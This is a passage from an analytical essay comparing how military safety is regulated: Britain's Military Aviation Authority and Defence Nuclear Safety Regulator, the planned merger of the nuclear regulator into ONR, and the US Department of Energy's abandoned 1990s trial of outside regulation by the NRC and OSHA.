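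The ministry could make this change easily because the MAA's authority came from a charter signed by the defence secretary, not from a statute like the one that protects Naval Reactors.

### How independent it is

The ministry chooses the regulator's leaders. Most of the MAA's staff in 2014 were military personnel, who would eventually need another posting. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) found that military staff moved on after 15 months to two years, which gave them little time to learn the job. The auditors reported no case of an officer going easy on a possible future commander.

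The ministry also pays for the regulator, and a shortage of staff can limit what a regulator does even if nobody overrules it. By 2012 the MAA had never been fully staffed, and the auditors thought that vacancies could affect its training. In 2017 they concluded that it did not have "enough of the right people".

The regulator does better on the power to stop work, as its ban on flying at one unit shows. But this power comes from a minister's charter, and the armed services still issue the releases that bring aircraft into service.

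The MAA receives reports of accidents and near misses from all three services, but it has not always been able to use them. In 2017 it was getting about 13,000 a year, and the system that held them had no electronic link to the database meant to show patterns of risk.

The DSA often criticises the ministry bluntly in its published annual report. The report omits the rating for the organisation that runs the nuclear weapons programme, because that rating is more highly classified. It refers readers to more detailed reports by each regulator, which the DSA circulates to the organisations concerned. Outsiders can therefore see the general verdict but little of the evidence.

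Critics say that regulation by serving officers is still self-regulation. *The Military Aviation Authority*, a campaigner's website, says that the MAA consists mainly of RAF people and consultants, with very few civilians. The claim about civilians does not fit the MAA's own figure of 40% in 2014. A stronger criticism is that the MAA is independent of the people who fly and maintain aircraft but not of the ministry that buys the aircraft and sets the budgets. Its defenders can answer that the head of the DSA reports to the defence secretary much as the CAA answers to the transport secretary, but the defence secretary, unlike the transport secretary, also runs an air force.

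The MAA is a regulator by Hood and Scott's definition, and unlike Naval Reactors it does not design the equipment it checks. But the defence secretary is responsible for both the MAA and the armed forces, so the same minister can end up deciding a conflict between safety and operations.

### What the auditors found

Haddon-Cave had recommended that outsiders audit the MAA. In 2012 the auditors judged most of his recommendations on regulation complete. They also found that MAA staff had been too busy to make full use of accident reports. They did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter and more consistent, which is a significant gap because a bad safety case contributed so much to the loss of XV230. The Ministry of Defence (2013) summarised the audit more generously, saying it confirmed that the MAA had met all the requirements of Haddon-Cave's report.

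The next panel visited in November 2014 and included people from the HSE, the CAA, the US Army and the French military aviation regulator. It called the MAA effective and fit for purpose, and was satisfied that the ministry had implemented the remaining recommendations as intended.

In 2017 the auditors still thought the MAA was "largely effective". The people they interviewed said they could not operate properly without it, though some worried that units had begun to rely on it to catch their mistakes. The MAA advised units on how to fix problems and then judged the results, so commanders were unsure whether it was there to help them or to police them. The panel recommended that the MAA consider unannounced audits.

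One of the audit's findings recalls the Nimrod. The RAF had effectively grounded its Sentry radar aircraft in 2016 after a routine inspection found serious electrical faults, and Aerossurance cites media reports that wiring under the floor was arcing and could have started a fire. MAA staff knew about the problem and were working on it, but when the auditors checked the MAA's risk database months later, it showed no sign of trouble with the Sentry. It is encouraging that the inspection found the hazard before it killed anyone, but the gap in the database is a concern because the MAA had planned to use such data to decide where to look next.

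These audits are useful but limited. The MAA's director asked for the 2017 audit, a retired air commodore led it, and one of the panel's nine members ran another regulator inside the DSA. The panel spent only five days on visits and interviews. None of the three panels tried to work out whether the MAA had reduced the number of accidents, which would be difficult because military aircraft crash rarely and fly very different missions from year to year.

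### The DSA's verdict on the ministry

The DSA rates its confidence that each part of the ministry controls its risks as substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory. In its 2025/26 report, it rated five of the eight organisations in its summary "limited" for safety, including the Army, the Navy and the organisation that buys equipment. The RAF's command got "moderate". All eight got "limited" for environmental protection.

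The RAF may have a better rating because the MAA improved flying safety more than the newer regulators improved other fields, or because a regulator led by RAF officers is easier on the RAF. The ban on flying is evidence against the second explanation, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out.

The DSA concluded that most failures came from people not applying existing policies. It complained that parts of the ministry treated committees and assurance paperwork as proof that they had risks under control, much as had happened with the Nimrod safety case. It also blamed a shortage of qualified staff in almost every field, and found weak safety cases for some older equipment.

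The DSA can order improvements but has trouble getting them finished. It began the year with 35 enforcement actions open, started 20 and closed 11, so it ended with 44. One improvement notice to a naval support organisation had been open since 2021. Many of the delays involved fuel and gas installations, which take a long time to repair and need money that the DSA does not control. The ministry did better with recommendations from accident investigations, reducing the number outstanding from 467 to 394.

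Senior leaders have also been slow to respond. The DSA saw "limited observable collective action" by the ministry's top safety committee on its previous report. For three years the DSA had raised weaknesses such as unclear ownership of risk and poor supervision, and it wrote that the ministry had failed to address them "until very recently". The clearest examples came from the Army's training on land, which the DSA was only then planning to include in its own inspections. The DSA did, however, call the submarine service's response to the previous year's criticism "first-class".

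The HSE also inspects the ministry, and in 2025/26 it issued one notice, about noise, which is a milder sanction than a Crown censure.

### Warnings about Ajax

The ministry extended the system of duty holders beyond aviation, and in 2013 it reported that every part of defence expected to have the system in place by the following spring. The Army's experience with Ajax, an armoured vehicle built by General Dynamics, suggests that even after this change, soldiers' concerns did not reliably reach people who would act on them.

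In November 2025 soldiers fell ill after working in Ajax vehicles during Exercise Titan Storm. A year later the Simcock Review found that the ministry had declared the vehicle ready for operations too early. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), the review found serious failures in quality, safety and assurance, and in how the organisation listened to its own people. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, admitted "we did not listen well enough." The review blamed optimism and poor communication, and found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers.

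The Army's Ajax vehicle programme resembles the Nimrod case fairly closely. In both, officials accepted assurances that the equipment was safe despite signs that it was not. With Ajax, the signs included complaints from the people inside the vehicle, which the Army did not heed (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*). An internal regulator can act on such complaints only if they reach it or if its inspectors ask the crews.

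The DSA's 2025/26 report, completed six months before the Simcock Review came out, rated the Army's equipment certification work "unsatisfactory" because of immature procedures and long-standing shortages of money and staff. That rating covers the Army's certification as a whole and is not specific to Ajax.

On 30 November 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard accepted the Simcock findings and announced another £2.2 billion for the Ajax programme. Lynch puts the programme's total cost at £8.5 billion for 589 vehicles. Most of the new money will pay for maintaining and operating the fleet, although *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as the price of fixing the vehicle. The rest covers changes such as an automatic track tensioner and a more comfortable crew compartment, which still have to pass trials. The Army has resumed limited training with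 Ajax, and General Dynamics must report to Pollard's office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality.

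## Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and its planned merger

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) covers the nuclear weapons programme and the reactors in the Royal Navy's submarines. Like the MAA, it is part of the Defence Safety Authority. The MAA regulates military flying almost alone, but DNSR shares its field with an external regulator, ONR, and at some sites both regulate the same equipment. The government now plans to merge DNSR into ONR. Supporters expect this to give defence regulation more expertise and more independence from the ministry. Critics of the wider reforms fear that ONR will come under pressure to serve the government's defence and growth plans.

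### What the law leaves out

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which nuclear sites are licensed, excludes reactors that form part of a means of transport, so a submarine at sea does not need a licence. The licensing requirement also does not bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence does not need a licence to run a naval base that holds nuclear submarines. A company with its own nuclear site needs one, even if it works only for the Navy.

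The ministry can depart from other safety laws too. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes a system of "Derogations, Exemptions, or Dis-applications" for cases where a defence body cannot fully comply with the law and has an overriding military reason to keep operating.

A policy statement by the defence secretary fills the gap by requiring the ministry to achieve safety outcomes at least as good as those the law requires. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's web page gives this requirement without qualification, but Fingleton qualifies it with "so far as reasonably practicable" in one place and "so far as practicable" in another. The difference matters in British safety law, where "reasonably" lets an operator weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. A court will probably never have to decide which version is right, because the requirement is ministry policy,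 not statute.

It is also hard to tell whether the ministry meets the standard. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to compare outcomes, as the US Navy's record showed, so in practice DNSR compares arrangements. It keeps its rules as close to ONR's as it thinks it can. This is a sensible substitute, but it means that if Parliament or ONR relaxes the civil standard, the ministry's obligation becomes weaker too.

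### One submarine, two regulators

Britain has 36 nuclear sites with a licence, an authorisation or both. A single submarine passes through several of them.

Rolls-Royce makes the reactor fuel in Derby, and BAE Systems builds the submarine at Barrow-in-Furness. Both companies hold site licences from ONR. At Barrow, DNSR also regulates the reactor from the time the builders first start it up. Once the submarine leaves for sea, there is no site to license, and DNSR alone regulates the reactor.

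The submarine's home port is the naval base at Faslane on the Clyde. The ministry runs the base under an authorisation from DNSR, while ONR enforces ordinary workplace safety law there. For a long refit the submarine goes to Devonport in Plymouth, where the Navy runs a naval base under an authorisation and Babcock runs the adjacent commercial dockyard under a licence. A submarine that moves between the two changes regulatory regimes. In the dockyard, roughly speaking, ONR oversees the dock and the systems that support the submarine, and DNSR oversees the reactor inside it.

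Fingleton found that in practice, operators at sites with both regulators have to satisfy two sets of nuclear rules, "often for the same asset", and that standards may differ between two halves of the same site. Some sites have informally agreed which regulator should take the lead, but most have not.

Nuclear weapons also move from licensed sites to an authorised one. The factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield have site licences, although warhead design remains a matter for the ministry. The finished weapons go to a DNSR-authorised depot at Coulport, near Faslane. Fingleton counted nine bodies that can authorise some part of the defence nuclear programme, but none that oversees all of it.

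### Conditions without legal force

A site licence has 36 conditions. Most require the operator to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, maintenance and incident reporting, without specifying exactly what it must do. ONR judges whether the arrangements are good enough. DNSR's authorisation conditions largely copy the licence conditions, but add further ones for military work that has no civil equivalent, and one for transport.

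The two regulators differ far more in what they can do about a breach. ONR can order an operator to shut down a dangerous activity and can prosecute. DNSR has no direct legal powers, because its authority comes from ministry policy. According to Fingleton, it can raise concerns, make recommendations and take a problem to the ministry's senior leaders, but cannot enforce the rules as ONR can.

DNSR describes itself as a "trusted independent regulator" that takes enforcement action where necessary. A commander who ignores it disobeys the Ministry of Defence, which can be serious in a disciplined service. The Military Aviation Authority's ban on flying at one unit shows that an internal regulator can stop work. But if the ministry's own leaders want a submarine to sail despite DNSR's objections, DNSR cannot appeal to anyone outside the ministry. The policy also leaves the ministry to judge,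 through its own regulator, whether its safety is as good as the law would require.

Legal powers would not help much without people able to use them. Fingleton concluded that Britain had too few qualified and experienced nuclear staff to deliver and regulate everything it had planned, and that the shortage affected both civil and defence work. Demand for these staff is growing because the Navy is building a new class of ballistic missile submarines and the government has committed to up to 12 attack submarines after that. In its latest annual report, the DSA described the same shortage of staff in almost every field it covers.

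Fingleton thought the staff shortage could lead the regulator to ask for more analysis than the risk justifies, because inexperienced people are less sure of their own judgement. A shortage could also lead it to miss problems. Both effects seem possible in the same organisation, which might scrutinise the documents it receives too closely while paying too little attention to what happens on the dockside.

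### What Fingleton found

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the review in February 2025. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led a taskforce of five, which published 47 recommendations in November. Most of them concern civil power stations. Fingleton's main complaint was that British nuclear regulation had become slow and expensive without making anyone much safer, and he blamed operators and ministers as well as regulators.

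Fingleton found that DNSR's heavy reliance on contractors undermined its oversight. The contractors repeated technical assessments that the operator had already done, which distracted DNSR from its main job of checking whether the operator was complying with the conditions of its authorisation. Operators also hired consultants to help with their safety cases. Fingleton thought this market "thrives on complexity", since a consultant has little reason to make a safety case shorter.

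He also thought DNSR had drifted into the ministry's own system of internal checks. British government bodies are supposed to manage risk through three "lines of defence", and a regulator should be outside all of them. The first line is the people who run an activity, who identify and control its risks. The second is other staff in the organisation who check that they do so, and the third is internal audit.

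In the submarine programme, Rolls-Royce is the technical authority for the reactor and does much of the detailed engineering review. Fingleton found that the ministry undervalued Rolls-Royce's internal checks, so the second and third lines reviewed the technical data again. DNSR had taken on a third-line role. This duplicates work, and a regulator that is part of an organisation's internal checks also cannot easily judge whether those checks work. The MAA's auditors had noticed a similar confusion of roles.

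Fingleton wanted the first line to do most of the technical review and the second to concentrate on procedures and a few high-risk areas. This would save work, but the Nimrod safety case, in which several reviewers missed the danger, is a reason for caution. The cure there was for somebody outside the project to read the technical argument properly, and Fingleton's plan would leave fewer people doing so. The case could also be read as supporting him, since extra reviewers are useless if each relies on the others.

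The public evidence for Fingleton's findings on defence is thin. The taskforce did not cite the responses it received, partly so that people would speak openly. Its support staff came from the energy department and the Ministry of Defence. Fingleton used a closed civil reactor at Winfrith in Dorset as a costed example of overlapping regulation. After four years of work to remove asbestos there, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of an approved plan. This caused a 12-month delay and cost about £8.5 million, with no change in how the contractor did the work. Similar problems may well occur in naval dockyards, but the Winfrith case does not show how often.

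### What the merger would change

Fingleton recommended that DNSR move into ONR as a "defence enclave". ONR employs more than 600 people, including specialists in earthquake analysis, reactor core physics and digital control systems. With access to these specialists, DNSR could hire fewer contractors. Inspectors with the right security clearance could move between civil and defence work, and operators with both a licence and an authorisation would deal with one organisation and one set of procedures.

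This is the best argument for the merger, because a ministry team regulating a small, secret programme can rarely afford a full-time expert in every subject. The argument is in slight tension with Fingleton's view that regulators already do too much technical assessment, but a regulator with its own experts can decide more quickly which assessments it needs.

As described, the merger would give DNSR's submarine inspectors a new employer but no new powers over submarines. Fingleton wanted DNSR's "non-statutory functions" to remain "uncompromised". The enclave within the merged regulator would go on regulating submarine reactors by authorisation, "without interference from civil statutory regulation". It would keep the exemptions and make its own policy where the defence secretary required it. The ministry would still decide requests for the enclave's information under the Freedom of Information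 Act.

Fingleton also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members under ONR's chief inspector, to settle disputes between regulators and make the largest decisions. One of two new deputy chief inspectors would be responsible for defence. But only members with security clearance would hear defence cases, and they would meet in private and publish nothing. The defence secretary might have the final say. The commission would have no authority over decisions about operating naval reactors or deploying nuclear weapons.

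The UK government accepted both ideas in March 2026. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised a "single nuclear regulatory framework" with "a firewall for critical national security". The merger could do more than move staff to a new employer if Parliament used it to give ONR legal powers over naval bases. The plan does not commit the government to this, and some of its other proposals go in the opposite direction. The government intends to create a special fast route for building on defence nuclear sites, with an alternative to the usual rules on protected habitats, so the ministry may end up with more special treatment under environmental law than it has now.

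The arguments for keeping the exemptions apply mainly to submarines on operations. They are weaker for a boat in a dry dock in Plymouth, where ONR already regulates the dock. A civil inspector who could order a reactor to shut down at sea might put the crew in greater danger. Britain also holds information that belongs to its allies, which Fingleton wanted kept from civil regulators. Fingleton noted that the merger raised treaty issues too. Australia and France, with which DNSR has formal arrangements, each have a separate regulator for military reactors.

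### Would the regulator be more independent?

After a merger, an inspector who displeased a senior naval officer would not depend on the Ministry of Defence for promotion, provided that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employed its defence inspectors directly rather than borrowing them from the Navy. The government has not said how they would be employed.

It is also unclear how the enclave would be funded. ONR recovers about 95% of its costs in fees from the operators it regulates. A legal duty to pay such fees would make it harder for the ministry to keep the enclave short of staff, but little would change if the ministry negotiated the enclave's budget each year. The plan seems to offer no improvement in publication, since the ministry would still control the release of its own information.

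The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has cautiously welcomed the merger. Its chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that he recognised the "potential benefits" and wanted to keep the burden on defence operators low without compromising safety standards (*'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty*, 2026). In ONR's *ONR welcomes government's response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce* (2026), he called ONR an "enabling regulator". He has to work with the ministers making these changes, so his support is weaker evidence than support from someone with no stake in them.

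On 1 August 2026 the government moved the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) from the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no nuclear policy of its own, to the energy department. Many people had told Fingleton that the old arrangement was an anomaly. Others worried about ONR's independence under a department whose job includes promoting nuclear power, and he made no recommendation. ONR says the energy department now handles its grant funding and board appointments, but that ONR keeps sole legal authority over regulatory decisions.

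This change has brought ONR closer to the energy department, which wants civil nuclear power stations built. But a regulator under that department would still be further from the operator of the submarines, the Ministry of Defence, than DNSR, which is part of the ministry.

### ONR and the government's priorities

Critics have stronger grounds for objecting to the government's plan for ONR's legal duties. At present ONR cannot take the wider benefits of nuclear power into account. The government wants to change this, but its response describes the change in two ways. In one place ONR gets "the ability to consider" national security, climate and economic growth, and in another it gets a "statutory objective to further the delivery" of the government's goals in those three areas.

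Allowing inspectors to consider national security is different from giving them an objective to further it. Suppose ONR inspectors want a dock closed for repairs, but the Navy says a submarine due to go on patrol needs it. Inspectors who may consider national security could listen to the Navy and still close the dock. If they had an objective to further it, they would have to explain why closing the dock was consistent with that objective, and the ministry could complain if the explanation was poor. Much would depend on whether Parliament's wording put safety first.

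In a letter to regulators and industry, HM Treasury listed the merger among steps to set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) "to maximise the success of our national priorities". ONR has adopted similar language in its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026), which gives its vision as a regulator "enabling innovation and growth". The plan also states that independent decisions will always be central to ONR's purpose, and it lists a "perceived loss of independence" among the risks to ONR's credibility.

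Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study nuclear policy at the University of Sussex, object to the reforms as a whole. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power and weapons as given, never compared nuclear power with cheaper alternatives, and called the current approach to risk overcautious without publishing evidence that others could check. They suspect that military needs are part of the reason for the reforms, because a civil nuclear industry helps sustain the skills and suppliers that submarines require. A longer extract in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) cites a study estimating that civil nuclear work provides more than £5 billion a year in value to military nuclear work.

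The military link they describe is more relevant to who should inspect a submarine than their comparison with other kinds of energy, which has little bearing on it. If civil and military nuclear work depend on each other as much as they say, a regulator responsible for both could face pressure from two departments, and a decision that slowed one programme might hurt the other. The £5 billion figure presumably depends on how the study divided shared costs, but the argument holds without a precise number.

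They are only partly right that Fingleton offered no evidence of excessive caution, because he did explain one example in detail. ONR regards an annual risk of death of one in a million, for a member of the public, as "broadly acceptable". The standard model of radiation harm adds a 5% risk of death for each sievert of dose. The dose that matches the acceptable risk is therefore

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts a year, or 0.02 millisieverts

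Fingleton considered the 0.02 millisievert target far too strict because the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert. The target is the level at which ONR stops spending its own time on further improvements, although the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. Whether the target wastes much money depends on how often inspectors and operators treat it as a limit, as Fingleton says they tend to.

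The government agreed with him and asked an expert panel to advise on how the nuclear industry should define acceptable risk. It also plans to define in law when the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, at which point an operator may decline to take it. It says neither change will reduce protection. If it is wrong, the Navy will be affected too, with or without a merger, because the ministry promises only to do as well as the law requires and DNSR models its rules on ONR's.

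### Progress so far

Fingleton wanted the merger by March 2026. The government instead promised final plans by autumn 2026 and a completed merger by the end of 2028. That timetable is not entirely consistent with Starmer's foreword to the same document, in which he promised to carry out every recommendation by the end of 2027 if Parliament had time.

The merger will need legislation. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in the King's Speech in May 2026 but gave little detail about its contents. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by barristers, Parliament would have to amend the Energy Act 2013, which established ONR, and possibly the Nuclear Installations Act. In June the energy minister Michael Shanks said the government would introduce the bill "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026).

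By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have introduced the bill or published its final plans for the merger. It introduced a different bill on 4 November, but the official summary in the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) mentions radioactive waste and not the merger. The wider reforms are also running late. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, which tracks the reforms, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. In November, Bradstock (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the government's target for the overhaul in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*.

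The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and DNSR remain separate. Since March they have worked together under an interim arrangement that makes ONR the default lead on large projects with several regulators. The arrangement needed no new law and leaves DNSR's powers unchanged. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, ONR modelled it on a group at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria, where six organisations have met since 2014 to remove obstacles to the clean-up. Fingleton admired the Sellafield group but warned that such cooperation had only worked where everyone agreed on an urgent priority.

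## Attempts to put the US Department of Energy under an outside regulator

Britain's plan to move its defence nuclear regulator into the civil one resembles a plan that the US Department of Energy (DOE) announced in 1996 and dropped in 1999. Under DOE's plan, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator, would have regulated nuclear safety at the department's laboratories and perhaps, years later, at its weapons plants. An advisory committee, a group of DOE's own executives and Congress's auditors all supported the plan, and a trial at three sites went fairly well. DOE still regulates itself, and since 2025 it has also regulated test reactors that private companies build.

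### How the weapons plants came to regulate themselves

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, nearly all American nuclear science belonged to the government. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb laboratories and built new ones. Later it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this "a very strong conflict of interest" in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025).

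Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The NRC took over regulation of civilian reactors when it opened the next year, while the laboratories and weapons plants went to a new energy research agency, which became part of DOE in 1977. Little changed for the plants because the commission's civilian reactor regulators had never regulated its own facilities, as NRC official Carl Paperiello explained at a meeting recorded in NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999).

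GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) traces DOE's exemption from outside safety regulation to concerns about national security. By 1998 DOE was the only federal agency whose sites were largely exempt from regulation by both the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It had 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites, and its defence and clean-up programmes funded 80% of them. OSHA has no authority where another federal agency sets or enforces its own safety rules. As Mande (1999) told Congress on OSHA's behalf, this exempts DOE's private contractors too, because DOE has chosen to regulate them itself.

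### How DOE polices its contractors

Contractors employ most of the workers at these sites, so DOE's safety officials spend much of their time regulating contractors rather than DOE itself. Some of DOE's safety rules are federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment. Others are internal directives called orders, which it can change on its own.

Under a 1988 law, DOE can fine contractors that break its nuclear safety regulations. Michaels (1999), then DOE's assistant secretary for safety, described the system to Congress. His office was an internal regulator that reported to the energy secretary rather than to the managers of the weapons or research programmes. It concentrated on the most serious breaches and encouraged contractors to avoid penalties by finding, reporting and correcting breaches themselves. In its first three years the programme took 34 enforcement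 actions and imposed $1.83 million in penalties. It had to waive $605,625, about a third of the total, because the law exempted certain non-profit contractors at the national laboratories.

The office could fine contractors but not DOE, which owned the buildings and decided how much each site could spend on repairs. Michaels said he modelled the office on the safety office of a first-class corporation, but such a corporation also has to satisfy outside inspectors.

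### From a promise to a trial

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety. Tara O'Toole, a DOE assistant secretary, later described this in NRC (1997) as a commitment to being "regulated like everybody else" now that the Cold War was over.

A 1994 nuclear safety bill would have required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license every new DOE nuclear facility and a federal commission to decide what to do about each existing one. Congress held hearings but did not pass it. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then set up an advisory committee, which recommended in December 1995 that outside bodies regulate almost every aspect of safety at DOE. The committee would have left DOE in charge of the safety of nuclear explosives and, at least at first, of security. It said DOE had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny, and called the contamination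 of its sites "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed".

The committee could not agree on who the regulator should be, and O'Toole, a member, called it a "hung jury". Some members wanted the NRC and others preferred DOE's existing advisory board, the DNFSB.

A year later a working group of DOE executives chose the NRC for nuclear safety and OSHA for worker safety, with a ten-year transition. The NRC would start with research facilities and move on to the clean-up sites after five years, which would give DOE time to close buildings it no longer needed. The government would decide about the weapons plants only at the end. On 20 December 1996 DOE announced that it would send Congress a bill to put the NRC in charge, but it never sent one.

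O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted a trial of outside regulation first. He and NRC chairman Shirley Jackson agreed on one in June 1997, and their agencies signed a formal agreement that November. The NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten sites over two years, and the agencies would then jointly recommend whether Congress should give the NRC legal authority. GAO stressed the word "whether" because DOE had already announced that Congress should. DOE officials replied that they were only being "more business-like".

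A trial was a sensible way to find out what regulation would cost. In 1995 the NRC had estimated that regulating all of DOE would require 1,100 to 1,600 extra staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, but it had little experience on which to base the estimate.

### What the pilots found

The NRC completed pilots at three sites. The first was Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which the University of California runs for DOE and which resembles the large universities the NRC already licensed. Inspectors examined the laboratory, and the team then prepared a mock licence application and a mock licence. The second pilot followed much the same steps at a centre in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers process highly radioactive elements by remote control behind heavy shielding. The third covered a pool at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that stored used fuel, mostly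 from research reactors.

The NRC found all three facilities operating safely. It could have licensed the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately, but the Savannah River pool needed some changes first. For example, the pool's system for tracking nuclear material would not have met NRC rules. The Oak Ridge centre held enough of certain heavy elements to make an accidental chain reaction possible. The NRC had no rules for this because none of its licensees had ever held that much.

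OSHA ran its own pilots with simulated inspections, citations and fines. It had found no serious hazards at DOE's Argonne laboratory in 1996, but it did find some at Oak Ridge in 1998 and at Berkeley in January 1999:

| | Oak Ridge | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities inspected | 16 | 16 |
| Alleged violations | 75 | 62 |
| Simulated fines | $75,000 | $58,000 |

OSHA classed 54 of the Oak Ridge violations as serious, and two needed immediate correction. DOE and its contractors knew in advance that the inspectors were coming and where they would look, whereas OSHA inspections are normally unannounced. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at private sites of the same size.

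According to Mande, OSHA and DOE also judged hazards differently. OSHA gave great weight to how badly a hazard could hurt someone, while DOE also considered likelihood and gave unlikely accidents a lower priority. If DOE could not fix a hazard immediately, it took interim precautions and asked for money. Known hazards could therefore remain for some time, and OSHA worried that people would blame the cost of fixing them on outside regulation.

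The NRC pilots are weak evidence about DOE as a whole. The sites were volunteers, and Berkeley's managers had been very confident of doing well. GAO pointed out that none of the three had a nuclear reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, which were the reasons for wanting outside regulation. The NRC estimated that regulating Berkeley would take a fifth of one employee's time each year. At that rate, seven people could regulate all 34 of DOE's nuclear sites, but the NRC estimated that the job would take at least 1,100.

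### The argument over cost

DOE estimated that moving the three sites to NRC regulation would cost it between $7 million and $23 million, plus $2 million to $4 million a year. The NRC expected to spend about $2 million on the transition and less than $1 million a year on inspections. Each agency was estimating its own spending, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the NRC also thought DOE's estimates were much too high.

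The largest disagreement was about Berkeley. DOE put the basic cost of the change there at $170,000, but warned of another $75 million if the NRC made the laboratory dismantle two disused particle accelerators early. Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, testified for GAO that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them. DOE had taken the $75 million from a 1992 report, although laboratory staff had given it newer figures about half as high. The NRC had said it would probably let the laboratory wait, and Paperiello pointed out that the NRC had no authority over accelerators anyway.

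DOE's cost estimate for Oak Ridge included about $4 million for radiation alarms that the NRC had said it would probably not require. DOE estimated a one-time cost of $5.3 million to $12.8 million for the Savannah River pool. The two agencies agreed that the pool's equipment and fuel-handling procedures would stay the same. DOE expected to spend the money on rewriting administrative documents and separating the pool's management from that of the rest of the site. Patricia Rathbun of the NRC commented that this would make the pool very expensive.

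DOE had some reason to be cautious, because the NRC might have refused waivers it seemed likely to grant. But DOE's cost estimates assumed that the NRC would apply every rule literally and that DOE would keep all of its own safety oversight. The second assumption made high costs almost inevitable.

### Richardson ends the programme

DOE's position changed within a few months. The Department of Energy (1998) told the DNFSB in August that it expected "clear benefits" from outside regulation, and in September it told GAO that it would propose a law covering some of its research laboratories. But on 19 February 1999 the new secretary, Bill Richardson, wrote to the Senate that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits. To him, the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits, and he planned no more pilots.

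Michaels gave DOE's reasons in more detail. DOE and the NRC had not settled whether DOE or the contractor should hold a licence. Some older buildings lacked their original construction plans, which made it hard to compare them with NRC standards. California would have to regulate the accelerators, so a laboratory might have three outside regulators. DOE thought it might do better to spend the money on cleaning up its sites. Richardson offered internal reforms instead, including a safety council under his deputy, a system to track whether sites had corrected problems, and stronger enforcement against contractors.

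Most of these difficulties had solutions. On 19 March 1999, the day its commissioners discussed the pilots, the NRC licensed DOE to store debris from the Three Mile Island accident at its Idaho site. This settled several of the same questions, such as who should hold the licence and whether the NRC could use DOE's environmental studies. By then the NRC was involved in more than 20 DOE projects.

The NRC commissioners were plainly annoyed. Edward McGaffigan complained that the Berkeley report had been ready for most of a year but DOE would not agree to release it. NRC and DOE staff had agreed in May 1998 on a section describing what NRC regulation would add, but DOE later cut most of it. In July the NRC sent Congress a separate report, which *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (Dicus, 1999) summarised. Dicus, who had become the NRC's chairman, testified that few changes would be necessary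 at the pilot sites and that the NRC could do the job if Congress paid for it.

Jones was more critical, saying that three successive secretaries had changed DOE's position, that its cost estimates "appear inflated", and that Richardson's conclusion conflicted with the pilots' results. She thought Congress had enough information to decide about facilities like those in the pilots. Her proposal was narrower than O'Leary's, and the evidence supported it better.

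### Later attempts

Congress tried again in 2001, when a House-Senate conference committee on DOE's budget told the department to plan for the NRC and OSHA to take over regulation of its ten science laboratories from the 2004 fiscal year. DOE responded in July 2002 with a plan to study costs and benefits at two laboratories before deciding whether to go ahead. It described its position as "neutral". In the same plan, DOE reported that within two years all ten laboratories could move to OSHA regulation and eight to NRC regulation.

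GAO argued in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* (Jones, 2002) that the remaining question was how to introduce outside regulation, not whether to. All the laboratory contractors it interviewed supported outside regulation, provided DOE reduced its own oversight. The major contractors thought they could then cut their safety and environmental staff by up to 30%. NASA needed only one safety or environmental specialist in its 23-person office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had outside regulators, while DOE had five in its 15-person office at Berkeley.

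These comparisons suggest that DOE's system was expensive, but they do not show that it was less safe. Contractors also have an interest in having fewer people check their work. British officials gave GAO somewhat better evidence about safety, though they were describing their own policy. They said that workers at Britain's two nuclear defence research sites had become freer to raise concerns after outside regulators took over much of the oversight.

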